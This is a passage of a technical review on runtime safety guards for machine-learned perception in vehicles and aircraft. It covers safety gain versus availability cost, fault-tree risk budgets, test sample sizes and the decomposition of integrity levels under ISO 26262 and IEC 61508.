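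The safety gain is 60/1,000 = 0.06, the residual hazard is 0.04 and the availability cost is 0.09. The safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's error rate, 0.10. A guard that rejected every image would have no residual hazard, but its availability cost would be 0.90. Rejecting 150 images at random would give an expected safety gain of only 0.015, so this guard catches four times as many errors as random rejection would on average.

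These counts treat all errors as equally dangerous. In their general form, the measures compare what happens to the whole system with and without the guard, which can give very different results. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations of a car meeting a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars, with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare. The guard stopped the car when image contrast was too low or when detections changed implausibly from one image to the next.

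The guard had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of only 0.065 when these were measured by detection errors. It also halved the accident rate, from 15% to 7.5%, but availability measured on the same basis fell by 80%. The setup exaggerates this loss because each run ended at the first stop, so the car could not drive on after a false alarm.

### Three guards for a runway detector

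In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used the simple form of the measures to test guards for a neural network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. In 20.2% of images, the network made an error, which meant that it missed the runway, reported a false one or placed its box too inaccurately.

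They combined three kinds of guard:

- The conditions guard compares the aircraft's position and attitude, which would come from other sensors, with the permitted approach path.
- The image guard checks whether brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges are within the range of the training images.
- The activation guard checks whether values in the network's last layer before the output resemble those from correct detections.

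The last column of the table gives the expected safety gain from rejecting the same share of images at random.

| Guard | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Activation | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| Conditions and activation | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
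| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together the guards removed almost half of the errors but needlessly rejected 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues concluded that availability was still too low for safety-critical use. They also stress that the guards complement each other, since the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. However, only the activation guard clearly beats random rejection on its own, and the full combination beats it by a small margin. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the conditions guard, which is meant to keep the system within its operational design domain even where the network happens to be right.

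The image guard is more useful when the image is degraded. Under the heaviest artificial noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images and the image guard rejected every one. The activation guard caught only about 6% of these errors, probably because the noise also disturbs the values it reads. But the image guard also rejects noisy images that the network gets right. Under the lightest noise, it rejected nearly every image, although the network was right on 68%. Under medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the image guard caught only about 16% of these errors.

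### Counting only hazardous errors

A guard may look better if it has to catch only the errors that could cause an accident. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* tests this with a guard based on fuzzy rules, which people can read and which let an image partly match a condition. The guard learned from 6,127 street images how weather, scene, time of day and image quality affect a car detector. The relevant hazard was that the detector would miss a stopped car in the vehicle's path.

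The fuzzy guard had an availability cost of 0.032, but its safety gain was zero. A neural-network guard had the highest safety gain, 0.0048, with a residual hazard of 0.0009 and an availability cost of 0.77. The paper argues that the fuzzy guard leaves a similar residual hazard to the other guards at a much lower availability cost, and its abstract claims a better increase in safety. The results do not support the abstract's claim for hazardous misses, because the system would have been just as safe without the guard and would have lost no availability.

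The test was also too small to rank the guards. The researchers had excluded conditions in which the detector was unreliable, and only about a dozen of the remaining images, roughly 0.5%, contained a hazardous miss. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every guard tested on the same images, but the totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057. The fuzzy guard did somewhat better when every missed object counted. About 55% of the images it rejected contained a miss, compared with 41% of all images.

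### Needless interventions

The needless interventions behind availability cost can be dangerous as well as inconvenient. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. Its guard rejects landing sites that appear to contain roads or buildings, and if no site is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The guard's safety gain was 0.805 when judged on individual sites but 0.108 when judged on where the drone would actually come down, because rejecting a good site sometimes left only worse options.

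Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) surveyed guards for learned perception in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* and found that researchers have paid far more attention to detecting errors than to how to respond to them. The usual responses are to alert a human driver, who may not react in time, or to brake hard, which may be unsafe on a motorway. The survey also describes milder responses, such as switching to a backup sensor, examining part of the scene at higher resolution, or using the label "vehicle" when the system cannot tell a car from a truck.

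*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft-taxiing system in which a neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line. The guard makes its own estimate from GPS, conventional image processing or inertial sensors, whichever is most reliable at the time. It can then let the aircraft continue normally, slow it down or halt it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives both the network and the guard time to improve their estimates, so this graded response avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

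To provoke errors, Cofer ran afternoon tests on a network trained only on morning images. Ferreira and colleagues report that the guard prevented every runway exit the network would have caused in the simulated tests. They give no figure for unnecessary stops, so the trade-off is unclear.

Guards also intervene when nothing is wrong. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) varied how many steps ahead a guard looked. At four steps, the setting the paper recommends, the guard triggered an average of 1.5 fallbacks on runs without any injected fault. At eight steps the average was 0.33.

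The best way to judge an alarm is to rerun the same situation with and without the response to it. *Dual Stress* (2026) did this for 85 simulated collisions, and braking at the alarm prevented 82 of them. It did not test braking at moments without an alarm, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the alarm's timing. *RESCUE* (2026) compared intervening on robot alarms with never intervening. With the more capable robot controllers, no guard demonstrably reduced the overall cost, even though the guards passed standard detection and timing checks in 61 of 75 cases. With the same alarms, replacing an immediate stop and reset with a scripted recovery reduced the excess cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4.

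### Choosing how often to intervene

A designer can compare the two kinds of error by estimating the harm from each. A guard reduces total harm if

safety gain × M > availability cost × N

where M is the average harm that a justified intervention prevents and N is the average harm that a needless one causes. For the invented guard, M has to be more than 1.5 times N. For the three runway guards together, it has to be more than 3.2 times N.

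The same comparison applies to each additional guard. Adding the image guard to the other two raises the safety gain by 0.023 and the availability cost by 0.108, so it is worthwhile only if M is at least about 4.7 times N. Rejecting more of the remaining images at random would give almost the same ratio. The image guard is therefore no more useful than random rejection on ordinary images, and whether to include it depends on how often the aircraft will encounter degraded images.

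A better network also changes the balance between safety and availability. Suppose retraining cuts the error rate in the invented example from 10% to 1%, while the guard still catches 60% of errors and rejects 10% of correct outputs. The safety gain falls to 0.006 and the availability loss rises to 0.099, so M now has to be 16.5 times N. Engineers may be able to keep the safety proof after retraining, but they still have to check whether the guard intervenes too often.

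For an emergency brake, N can be large because a needless intervention is ghost braking. A guard that brakes fully at every doubt could easily do more harm than good. With the same alarms, a guard that first eases off the accelerator would have a much smaller N, but it would prevent less harm when a pedestrian really is in the road.

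## Dividing a risk target into error rates for the component

Comparing safety gain with lost availability shows whether a guard is worth having, but not whether the system is safe enough. To judge that, engineers need a tolerable accident rate for the whole system and a way to work out from it how often the learned component may be wrong. The road vehicle standards give little help with the second step. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used for BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It notes that ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle's acceptance criterion down to the components but does not explain clearly how, while ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that this has already been done.

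### Where the target comes from

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) distinguishes absolute notions of safety, which assume no risk, from relative ones, which include a criterion for acceptable risk. Only a relative notion gives engineers a numerical risk target.

Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, applied three principles from a European railway standard to automated cars on German motorways:

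- "Generally at least as good as" (GAMAB, from the French) means that a new system may not be riskier than the existing system it replaces.
- Minimum endogenous mortality starts from the death rate of the safest age group, children of about ten. A single technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that rate, which is about 2.5×10⁻⁶ deaths per person per year.
- "As low as reasonably practicable" uses two limits. A risk above about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, roughly that of road traffic, is unacceptable. Below about 10⁻⁷, roughly the chance of being struck by lightning, nobody expects any action. In between, developers must reduce the risk as far as is reasonable.

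The acceptable risk also depends on who bears it. For people who choose to use an automated car, Junietz and colleagues added the first two limits to get 2.15×10⁻⁹ deaths per kilometre. Other road users did not choose the risk and gain little from it, so new kinds of accident should cause them no more than 2.5×10⁻⁷ deaths per person per year. They meet more automated cars as the fleet grows, so the limit for each car becomes stricter, and a target that was right at launch can become too lax. By this calculation, the limit based on other road users becomes stricter than the users' limit at about 1.6 million automated cars in Germany.

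Aviation regulators set risk targets by the severity of the failure. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives the limit as 10⁻³ per flight hour for a minor failure condition, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that no major framework for regulating AI contains a comparable number. They want a public authority to set one because the choice, much like that of a speed limit, is a value judgement.

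Borrowing a risk target from another industry can greatly change the task. The limit that Junietz and colleagues give for users is about 2×10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at 100 km/h, about 200 times aviation's 10⁻⁹.

### Dividing the target with a fault tree

A fault tree starts from the hazardous event and works back to its possible causes. When any one cause is enough, engineers join the causes with an OR gate and add their probabilities, which is accurate enough for rare events. When several causes must occur together, they use an AND gate and multiply the probabilities if the causes are independent. They use a voting gate when some minimum number of identical parts must fail.

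Engineers give each cause at the bottom of the tree a risk budget, then calculate upwards to check that the total stays within the target. If three causes can each trigger an event with a limit of 10⁻³, their budgets might be 5×10⁻⁴, 4×10⁻⁴ and 1×10⁻⁴. The method doesn't determine the split, but a sensible one gives the largest share to the part that is hardest to improve.

Aviation has so far given such budgets only to hardware. For software, the guidelines prescribe a level of rigour and deliberately avoid failure probabilities, since a program either contains an error or does not. Pai departs from this practice by including the learned component's errors in the fault tree. The component's failure probability is the total frequency in service of the images that the network gets wrong.

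### Twelve images of a runway sign

Pai's example is an aircraft emergency braking system that warns the crew when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The learned component prepares camera images, uses a neural network to look for the sign in them, and then decides whether enough images contain it. Pilots are still expected to see the signs themselves, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure condition.

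The budget shrinks in three steps:

1. The limit for a minor failure condition is 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. The fault tree leaves 4×10⁻⁴ per flight for signs that the component misses. An average flight lasts four hours, so the overall limit is about 4×10⁻³ per flight, and missed signs get a tenth of it. The rest is for other causes, such as hardware failures and a malfunctioning warning display.
3. An aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average, which halves the budget to 2×10⁻⁴. Pai states this figure per taxi operation, which is the same as per sign if the aircraft meets one sign before take-off and one after landing.

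The next step is to convert the error rate per sign into an error rate per image. The network must recognize the sign from at most 85 metres. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 66 metres while the pilot reacts for three seconds and then brakes. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which the system collects 12 images. The system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of these images, so it fails to confirm the sign if the network misses it in seven or more.

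If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, and the images are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of losing the sign:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are missed. The result is 2×10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit for p slightly lower, at 0.1, which gives 5×10⁻⁵. A developer can test this as a recall requirement: the network must have a recall of at least 0.9, meaning that it detects at least 90% of the signs in the test images.

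The limit on p depends on the confirmation threshold. Requiring seven detections would lower it to about 0.08, and requiring only five would raise it to about 0.17. In an earlier safety assessment of the same system, Dmitriev and colleagues treated the confirmation step as part of the braking controller and chose five detections and a miss probability of 0.19. The binomial formula gives about 4×10⁻⁴ for that combination, twice the budget.

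A low threshold also makes false alarms more likely, and the derivation covers only taxiing runs in which a sign is present. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

One of the derived requirements looks unworkable. It limits the share of missed images in each set of 12 to 0.187, which allows two misses but not three. Under Pai's own model, a network with a miss probability of exactly 0.1 would miss three or more images in about 11% of sets, so it would break this requirement while easily staying within the safety budget.

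### When the images fail together

The binomial formula assumes that misses in different images are independent. That is implausible for twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds, just as it was for the pedestrians in dark coats.

If the images always fail together, the 12 images count as one, and the miss probability per image must be at most 2×10⁻⁴, about 600 times stricter than 0.124. A network that missed every image of one sign in ten and no image of the others would have the required recall of 0.9, but it would miss 10% of all signs, 500 times the budget.

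Much weaker dependence is enough to exceed the budget. For example, a network's misses might be independent, with p = 0.1, except that one sign in a thousand is too faded for the network ever to detect. These faded signs raise the miss rate per image only from 0.100 to 0.101, a change no ordinary test would detect, but they raise the probability of losing a sign from 5×10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻³, five times the budget.

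The formula is even more misleading for strict targets. If a missing alert were catastrophic, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the same division would leave 2×10⁻¹⁰ per sign. According to the formula, a network that missed 1.6% of images would meet that limit. A target a million times stricter would require a miss rate only about eight times lower, because the formula raises the miss probability to the seventh power or higher.

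Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated and that the independence condition does not hold, but argues that the formula serves only to set requirements. Developers must verify those requirements with realistic image sequences rather than with the formula. Pai also argues that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so any component that meets the requirements will also meet the safety objective.

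That last argument works for the requirement on whole signs, which restates the objective. It fails for the requirement on single images, because a network can meet that requirement and still lose every tenth sign. The safety case therefore has to rest on a test that counts lost signs. The figure of 0.1 is still useful to developers as a first check, since a network that fails it will almost certainly lose too many signs. Adding a requirement on clusters of misses would make the figure safer to use, and SMIRK has such a requirement in its limit on sequences of five images.

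### Generalization error as a failure probability

In machine learning, how often a model is wrong on new data is called its generalization error. Pai proves that for a yes-or-no classifier, with each mistake counted as one, the generalization error equals the failure probability in the fault tree. The proof is short because both are averages of the same mistakes over the same inputs. Safety engineers can therefore use statistical results from machine learning.

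Nobody can measure the generalization error exactly, so developers estimate it from a test set. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, the bound that Li and colleagues applied to perception contracts, to find the number of samples needed:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the tolerated difference between the measured and the true error rate, and δ is the probability of exceeding it. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between the requirement of 0.1 and the limit of 0.124, and δ to 0.001. With these values, Hoeffding's inequality requires 26,393 independent samples. Twelve images of one sign are not 12 independent samples, so the images must come from many thousands of separate encounters. The inequality is pessimistic because it holds for every distribution. A normal approximation would need only about 6,800 samples.

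Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed a related approach that starts from the training data. A generalization bound of this kind has the form

true error ≤ training error + a term for complexity

The added term is there because the network may have merely memorized its training examples. Engineers would use the upper bound instead of the measured error in the hazard analysis, and collect more training data if the result exceeded the tolerable hazard rate.

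Kaindl and Kramer acknowledged that the bounds available for deep networks were still orders of magnitude larger than the measured errors. The bounds could help developers rank models, but if used as failure probabilities, they would use up almost any risk budget. A separate test set avoids this problem because the network could not have memorized it.

Both approaches, like the estimates for perception contracts, need data from the conditions in which the system will operate. Kaindl and Kramer therefore want the classifier to give no classification for inputs outside its domain, and Pai asks developers to describe how often each kind of input occurs.

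### Budgets weighted by exposure

A single error rate conceals the conditions that cause the errors. In a case study of an emergency brake, Levy and Perl divide the budget among sun glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise in the sensor. They weight each failure probability by how often the condition occurs:

ω₁·P₁ + ω₂·P₂ + … ≤ δ

ω is the exposure to a condition, P is the failure probability in that condition, and δ is the total budget. They give no measured values, so the following table uses invented ones. It assumes that the brake may miss one pedestrian in 10,000.

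| Condition | Share of encounters | Allowed miss probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 90% | 2×10⁻⁵ | 1.8×10⁻⁵ |
| Glare | 9% | 5×10⁻⁴ | 4.5×10⁻⁵ |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 3×10⁻³ | 3.0×10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 100% | | 9.3×10⁻⁵ |

Because scratches are rare, the network is allowed an error rate 150 times higher with a scratched lens than with a clear view. Developers can also use this allocation to see where improvements would reduce risk. Halving the misses in glare would reduce it more than eliminating those in clear conditions.

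The weights are safety assumptions. If the car is sold in a region where glare affects 18% of encounters, the total rises to about 1.4×10⁻⁴ and exceeds the budget, although the network is unchanged. Weighting also permits a high risk in rare conditions, which may be hard to defend to people who regularly drive in them.

Real conditions also overlap. Levy and Perl give sensor noise a weight of 1 because it is always present, so an image with glare is also noisy. Adding the failure rates for glare and noise may count some failures twice, which is cautious, but testing each condition alone would miss failures that only the combination causes.

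Their verification method has more serious gaps. They adopt aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour as the budget and compare it with the probability that a random disturbance makes the network misclassify an image. These figures have different units, and to convert one into the other, engineers would need to know how many pedestrians the car meets per hour and how many misclassified images it takes to miss one. The method also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so it doesn't count pedestrians whom the network misses without any disturbance.

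The required sample size is also impractical. Levy and Perl write that Hoeffding's inequality lets developers calculate it in advance for a target of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but they do not give the result. With a margin of error equal to the target, the test would need about 2.3×10¹⁸ images, which would take some 73,000 years at a million images per second.

### Budgets by type of incident

Weighting by exposure works if engineers know how often each situation occurs. An automated vehicle's driving partly determines this, because a car that slows down near parked vehicles has to brake hard less often. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) therefore start from the consequences for people. They consider the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 unsuitable for automated driving, partly because nobody can list all the situations the vehicle may encounter.

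Their risk norm sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence. The example has three classes of injury (light, moderate and fatal) and three for lesser harm, such as damaged bodywork or a badly frightened pedestrian. Designers then define types of incident and estimate how each type contributes to the classes. For collisions and near misses with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, Warg and colleagues suggest three:

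- The vehicle passes closer than one metre at more than 10 km/h without touching the person.
- The vehicle hits the person at less than 10 km/h, causing light or moderate injuries.
- The vehicle hits the person at between 10 and 70 km/h, which may be fatal.

For every class, the contributions of all incident types must add up to less than the limit. Suppose 70% of slow collisions cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. If the norm allows three moderate injuries per million hours and faster collisions already account for 1.5, slow collisions may cause at most 1.5, which limits them to five per million hours. Each such limit on an incident type becomes a safety goal.

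Designers can make this set of goals complete by defining the incident types so that every conceivable incident belongs to exactly one. Completeness is much harder to show for a list of situations. The norm also has one budget for all causes, whether a chip failure, a software bug or a network's failure to detect someone, because the harm to an injured pedestrian is the same in each case. The budget is a number, so each part's share shrinks as designers divide it among more parts, whereas an integrity level stays the same even when thousands of software elements inherit it from one goal.

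To derive a requirement for perception, engineers still have to convert accident frequencies into accident probabilities per encounter. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) divides the average time between encounters by the minimum time the norm requires between accidents. To illustrate with invented figures, if the norm allows one collision of a certain severity per 100 million hours, and a pedestrian steps in front of the car once an hour in town, the car may hit at most one in 100 million of them. On a motorway where this happens once every 100 hours, it may hit at most one in a million. The same detector can therefore be adequate on the motorway but not in town.

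The norm has its own weaknesses. The split between light and moderate injuries has to come from accident statistics, which describe crashes caused by human drivers. A total can also hide an unfair distribution. Warg and colleagues warn that it would hardly be acceptable if children, who are harder to detect, accounted for all the permitted deaths. They expect some people to object to a document that states how many deaths a product may cause, and reply that such numbers are already implicit in existing standards. Warg's co-author Gyllenhammar later proposed with Fredriksson that the vehicle itself assess, while driving, whether it is meeting the norm.

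### What testing can support

However engineers set the target error rate, somebody has to show that the component meets it. The most favourable test result is no failures. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on p, which is about 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below a target t therefore takes about 3/t trials without a failure.

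| Target | Test without a single failure |
|---|---|
| One lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, with an attentive driver (an example from Werling and colleagues) | 3,000 hours |
| 2×10⁻⁴ missed signs per encounter (Pai) | 15,000 signs |
| 2.15×10⁻⁹ deaths per kilometre (Junietz and colleagues) | 1.4 billion kilometres |
| 10⁻⁹ failures per hour (Levy and Perl) | 3 billion hours |

Ordinary road tests can demonstrate the lane-keeping target, which is so modest only because the driver corrects most errors. Demonstrating Pai's target is feasible with effort. At two signs per flight, 15,000 encounters take 7,500 flights, though a test vehicle or recorded images could provide them faster. One missed sign would raise the required number of encounters to about 23,700. The encounters also have to be independent, so repeatedly driving past the same sign on one afternoon would provide very little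 evidence.

This direct test is not much harder than the indirect one. At the 99.9% confidence that Pai chose for the error rate per image, the direct test requires about 34,500 signs without a miss, while the indirect test requires 26,393 independent samples. The direct test is the better use of the data because it requires no assumption about how misses cluster within an encounter.

The last two targets cannot be tested before launch. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years of continuous driving for one car, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000. Junietz and colleagues conclude that manufacturers cannot prove statistically that they meet their safety targets before bringing a system to market. They suggest limiting the number of vehicles at first and monitoring them closely. They note that new generations of airliners have also started with a higher rate of fatal accidents than the previous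 generation and ended up with a lower one.

Werling and colleagues call the attempt to prove safety only by driving the "approval trap" and avoid it by testing parts separately. In their example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the camera misses no pedestrians, the lidar misses one and the radar misses two. Allowing for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate the miss probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is 1.1×10⁻⁵. Testing the whole system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters to reach the same estimate, so testing the sensors separately takes 99% less data.

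The saving depends entirely on independence, as it did with the 12 images. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 occurs in fog so dense that all three sensors fail. That alone adds 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability, about nine times the calculated figure. A sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such case. Werling and colleagues present independence only as a first assumption, and their full method also examines how the sensors' performance depends on shared conditions.

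### What learned sensors can plausibly claim

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of safety case templates from the consultancy Adelard, asked which claims about learned sensors the available evidence could support. Their examples, which they call rather speculative, are modest:

- A tracker identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least one second.
- A detector finds the traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them.
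- A detector with satellite positioning and a map correctly identifies 95% of the traffic lights in the city of Vitoria, with 60% confidence.

They also point out that common benchmark scores, such as average precision, do not translate into the failures per demand that a fault tree requires. Evidence from whole vehicles was no stronger. An automated car handed over control 110 times in 1.4 million miles, from which they derived an upper bound of 89 crashes per million miles, compared with about two for conventional cars in the United States.

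Detectors have improved since 2021, but the runway detector that Dario and colleagues tested in 2026 still made an error in 20% of images. Error rates are far above the budgets even for undemanding functions. A tracker that misses one pedestrian in five over a second has an error rate a thousand times higher than Pai's budget for signs, and that budget is for a failure that regulators class as minor.

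Bloomfield and colleagues expect designers to close part of the gap by combining sensors. Five independent sensors that each detect 90% of objects would together detect 99.1% by majority vote. They would still miss more than 40 times as many objects as Pai's budget allows, and the detection rate would be lower if all five performed worse in rain.

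## Integrity levels, redundancy and the independence they require

Learned sensors are wrong far more often than most risk budgets allow, so designers combine several parts and divide the responsibility for safety among them. Standards let designers divide it by integrity levels, which grade the rigour of development, rather than by probabilities.

### What an integrity level grades

No statistical way of measuring software reliability is broadly accepted. Werling and colleagues explain that standards therefore rely on methods that have worked in past projects, and grade these methods by strictness. Under IEC 61508, engineers can work out how often a safety function may fail, round the result to a power of ten and read off a safety integrity level (SIL). The standard has one scale for functions that act less than once a year and another for functions in more frequent or continuous use.

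| Level | Failures per demand (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

For software, engineers follow the SIL 3 methods instead of measuring a SIL 3 failure rate. For hardware, they can add up known failure rates and compare the total with a limit.

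ISO 26262 derives the ASIL from ratings of severity, exposure and controllability, without calculating a permitted failure rate, so nobody can read a failure rate from an ASIL. Werling and colleagues show how far ASILs and SILs can diverge with the example of a traffic jam in which the vehicle ahead of an automated car steers around another vehicle standing between two lanes. They assume that this happens once every 50 hours, that the car always crashes if it does not react, and that one crash in ten causes an injury of a given severity. If such injuries may occur at most once per billion hours, the car may fail to react in at most one of two million cases. The ISO ratings give this requirement ASIL B, the second-lowest level, but it allows only 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which is on the border between the two highest SILs.

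The integrity level determines how much work the developers must do. For software at ASIL B, Werling and colleagues list static analysis of the code and tests that run every statement and branch. But they note that ISO/PAS 8800 does not vary its methods for learned components by integrity level. Raising a network from ASIL B to ASIL D therefore adds work on the surrounding software, but developers get little guidance on how much better the training data has to be.

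Higher integrity levels cost more, though estimates of the difference vary. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) uses published estimates in which SIL 3 software costs 1.7 to 5.2 times as much as software without a level. Designers therefore have a strong incentive to assign high levels to as few parts as possible.

### Splitting a level between parts

ASIL decomposition replaces one safety requirement with two redundant ones that may each carry a lower level. The rules are in Part 9 of ISO 26262, which ISO (2018) has listed for revision since July 2024. No Magic, a maker of modelling software, lists the permitted splits in its documentation:

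| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

QM stands for ordinary quality management, meaning no safety level. The letter in brackets records the original level. Designers may split a part again, so a D requirement can end up as four A(D) parts.

If A counts as one point, B as two, C as three and D as four, the points on both sides of every split are equal. Failure probabilities multiply in the same way when each level stands for a factor of ten, since 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴. That multiplication is valid only for independent failures, and the rules also require independence. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), each of the two requirements must achieve the safety goal by itself, and designers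 must allocate them to sufficiently independent parts. Otherwise both parts keep the original level.

If functions with different SILs share a computer, IEC 61508 also requires developers to bring all of the software up to the highest SIL unless they show that the functions are independent. This is expensive for conventional software and may be impossible for a neural network that shares a processor with a SIL 3 guard, because nobody knows how to train a network to SIL 3. Such a design therefore depends on the kind of separation that Nesti and colleagues achieved with a hypervisor, and engineers have to show that the separation works.

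Aviation grades development from level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. When only a combination of failures in independent parts can cause a catastrophe, the guideline ARP4754A lets designers develop two of the parts to level B. Or they can develop one part to level A and the others to the level their own failures require, but not below C. This minimum makes aviation stricter than the D + QM split for road vehicles. A learned component that could contribute to a catastrophe would need at least level C, no matter how good its guard is.

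*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) derives aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each of ten systems could fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible failures, and each may happen at most about once in 10⁹ hours if none should occur in the fleet's lifetime. The paper also reports that experts from several certification authorities doubted whether careful development alone could justify that much confidence in software, and recommended simple designs or redundant, diverse ones.

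### When the guard carries the whole level

The most common allocation for a learned component is D + QM or its equivalent at a lower level. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes how it works under IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. The guard takes over the level that the hazard analysis first gave to the learned component, and the component then counts as unrelated to safety. Engineers have to show three things:

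- The guard prevents the hazard by itself, whatever the component does.
- No shared cause can disable both, and a failure of the component cannot spread to the guard.
- The guard meets the full level, together with the sensors and actuators it needs.

The allocation works well for a lane-keeping system with an attentive driver. Werling and colleagues point out that a driver cannot hold the car in its lane against extreme steering forces, even with both hands on the wheel, so preventing them is an ASIL D requirement. A limiter can do this by capping the force and speed of steering, without a camera or information about the road. A network with a limiter can still let the car drift gently out of its lane, but the driver can easily correct that, so the network needs no ASIL.

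Without an attentive driver, a gentle drift can also kill someone, and the limiter is no help because the steering stays within its limits.

| Wrong behaviour | What prevents the accident | Level left for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Violent steering | The limiter | None |
| Gentle drift, attentive driver | The driver | None |
| Gentle drift, no attentive driver | Only something that can locate the lane | The full level, unless a second, independent part can locate the lane |

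Designers therefore have to make the allocation separately for each hazard. Bansal and colleagues' lidar guard could take over the requirement to stop for stationary obstacles within its proven limits, but the network would keep its integrity level for a cyclist approaching from the side. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) lists the monitor's feasibility as one of the main design challenges.

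Some proposals apply the rules too loosely. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) combines a learned component for an ASIL D function, a monitor verified to a lower level such as B, and a verified mechanism that brings the system to a safe state. Under the table of splits, a B(D) monitor is enough only if the other part also meets B(D), and the paper describes the learned component as hard to verify. If that component has no level, the monitor needs D. The safe-state mechanism doesn't make up for a weaker monitor because it acts only after the monitor has raised an alarm.

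### Guards that need learned perception

For the traffic-jam example, Werling and colleagues use a learned guard. A comfort channel normally drives the car and has no safety responsibility. Three emergency channels, one each for camera, radar and lidar, track obstacles with neural networks. Each channel signals for full braking if the car gets too close to an obstacle, and the car brakes when at least two channels do so. BMW's production system is slightly more complicated, but it also switches to a safe fallback path when two sensor channels report a violation.

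The comfort channel has no ASIL, but all three emergency channels, including their networks, keep ASIL B. The vote stops a software bug in one channel from reaching the brakes, but ISO 26262 allows ASIL B to be split among the channels only if each meets the original requirement by itself, and a network that sometimes misses obstacles does not.

Werling and colleagues call this a limitation of the standard. Their figures for pedestrian detection, quoted earlier, give some support to both sides. With all three sensors working, the vote fails in 1.1×10⁻⁵ of encounters, if the sensors fail independently. If a bug disabled the camera, the lidar and radar would both have to detect every pedestrian, and the vote would fail in about 5×10⁻³ of encounters, some 450 times as often. The vote therefore needs all three channels to make up for each other's misses, which is a good reason for ISO's caution.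 But the bug would have to disable the camera in about one of every 450 encounters to double the overall risk, and even modest software should do better than that. To use this argument, however, engineers would need a failure probability for the software, and integrity levels exist because engineers seldom have one.

### Two channels and a shared cause

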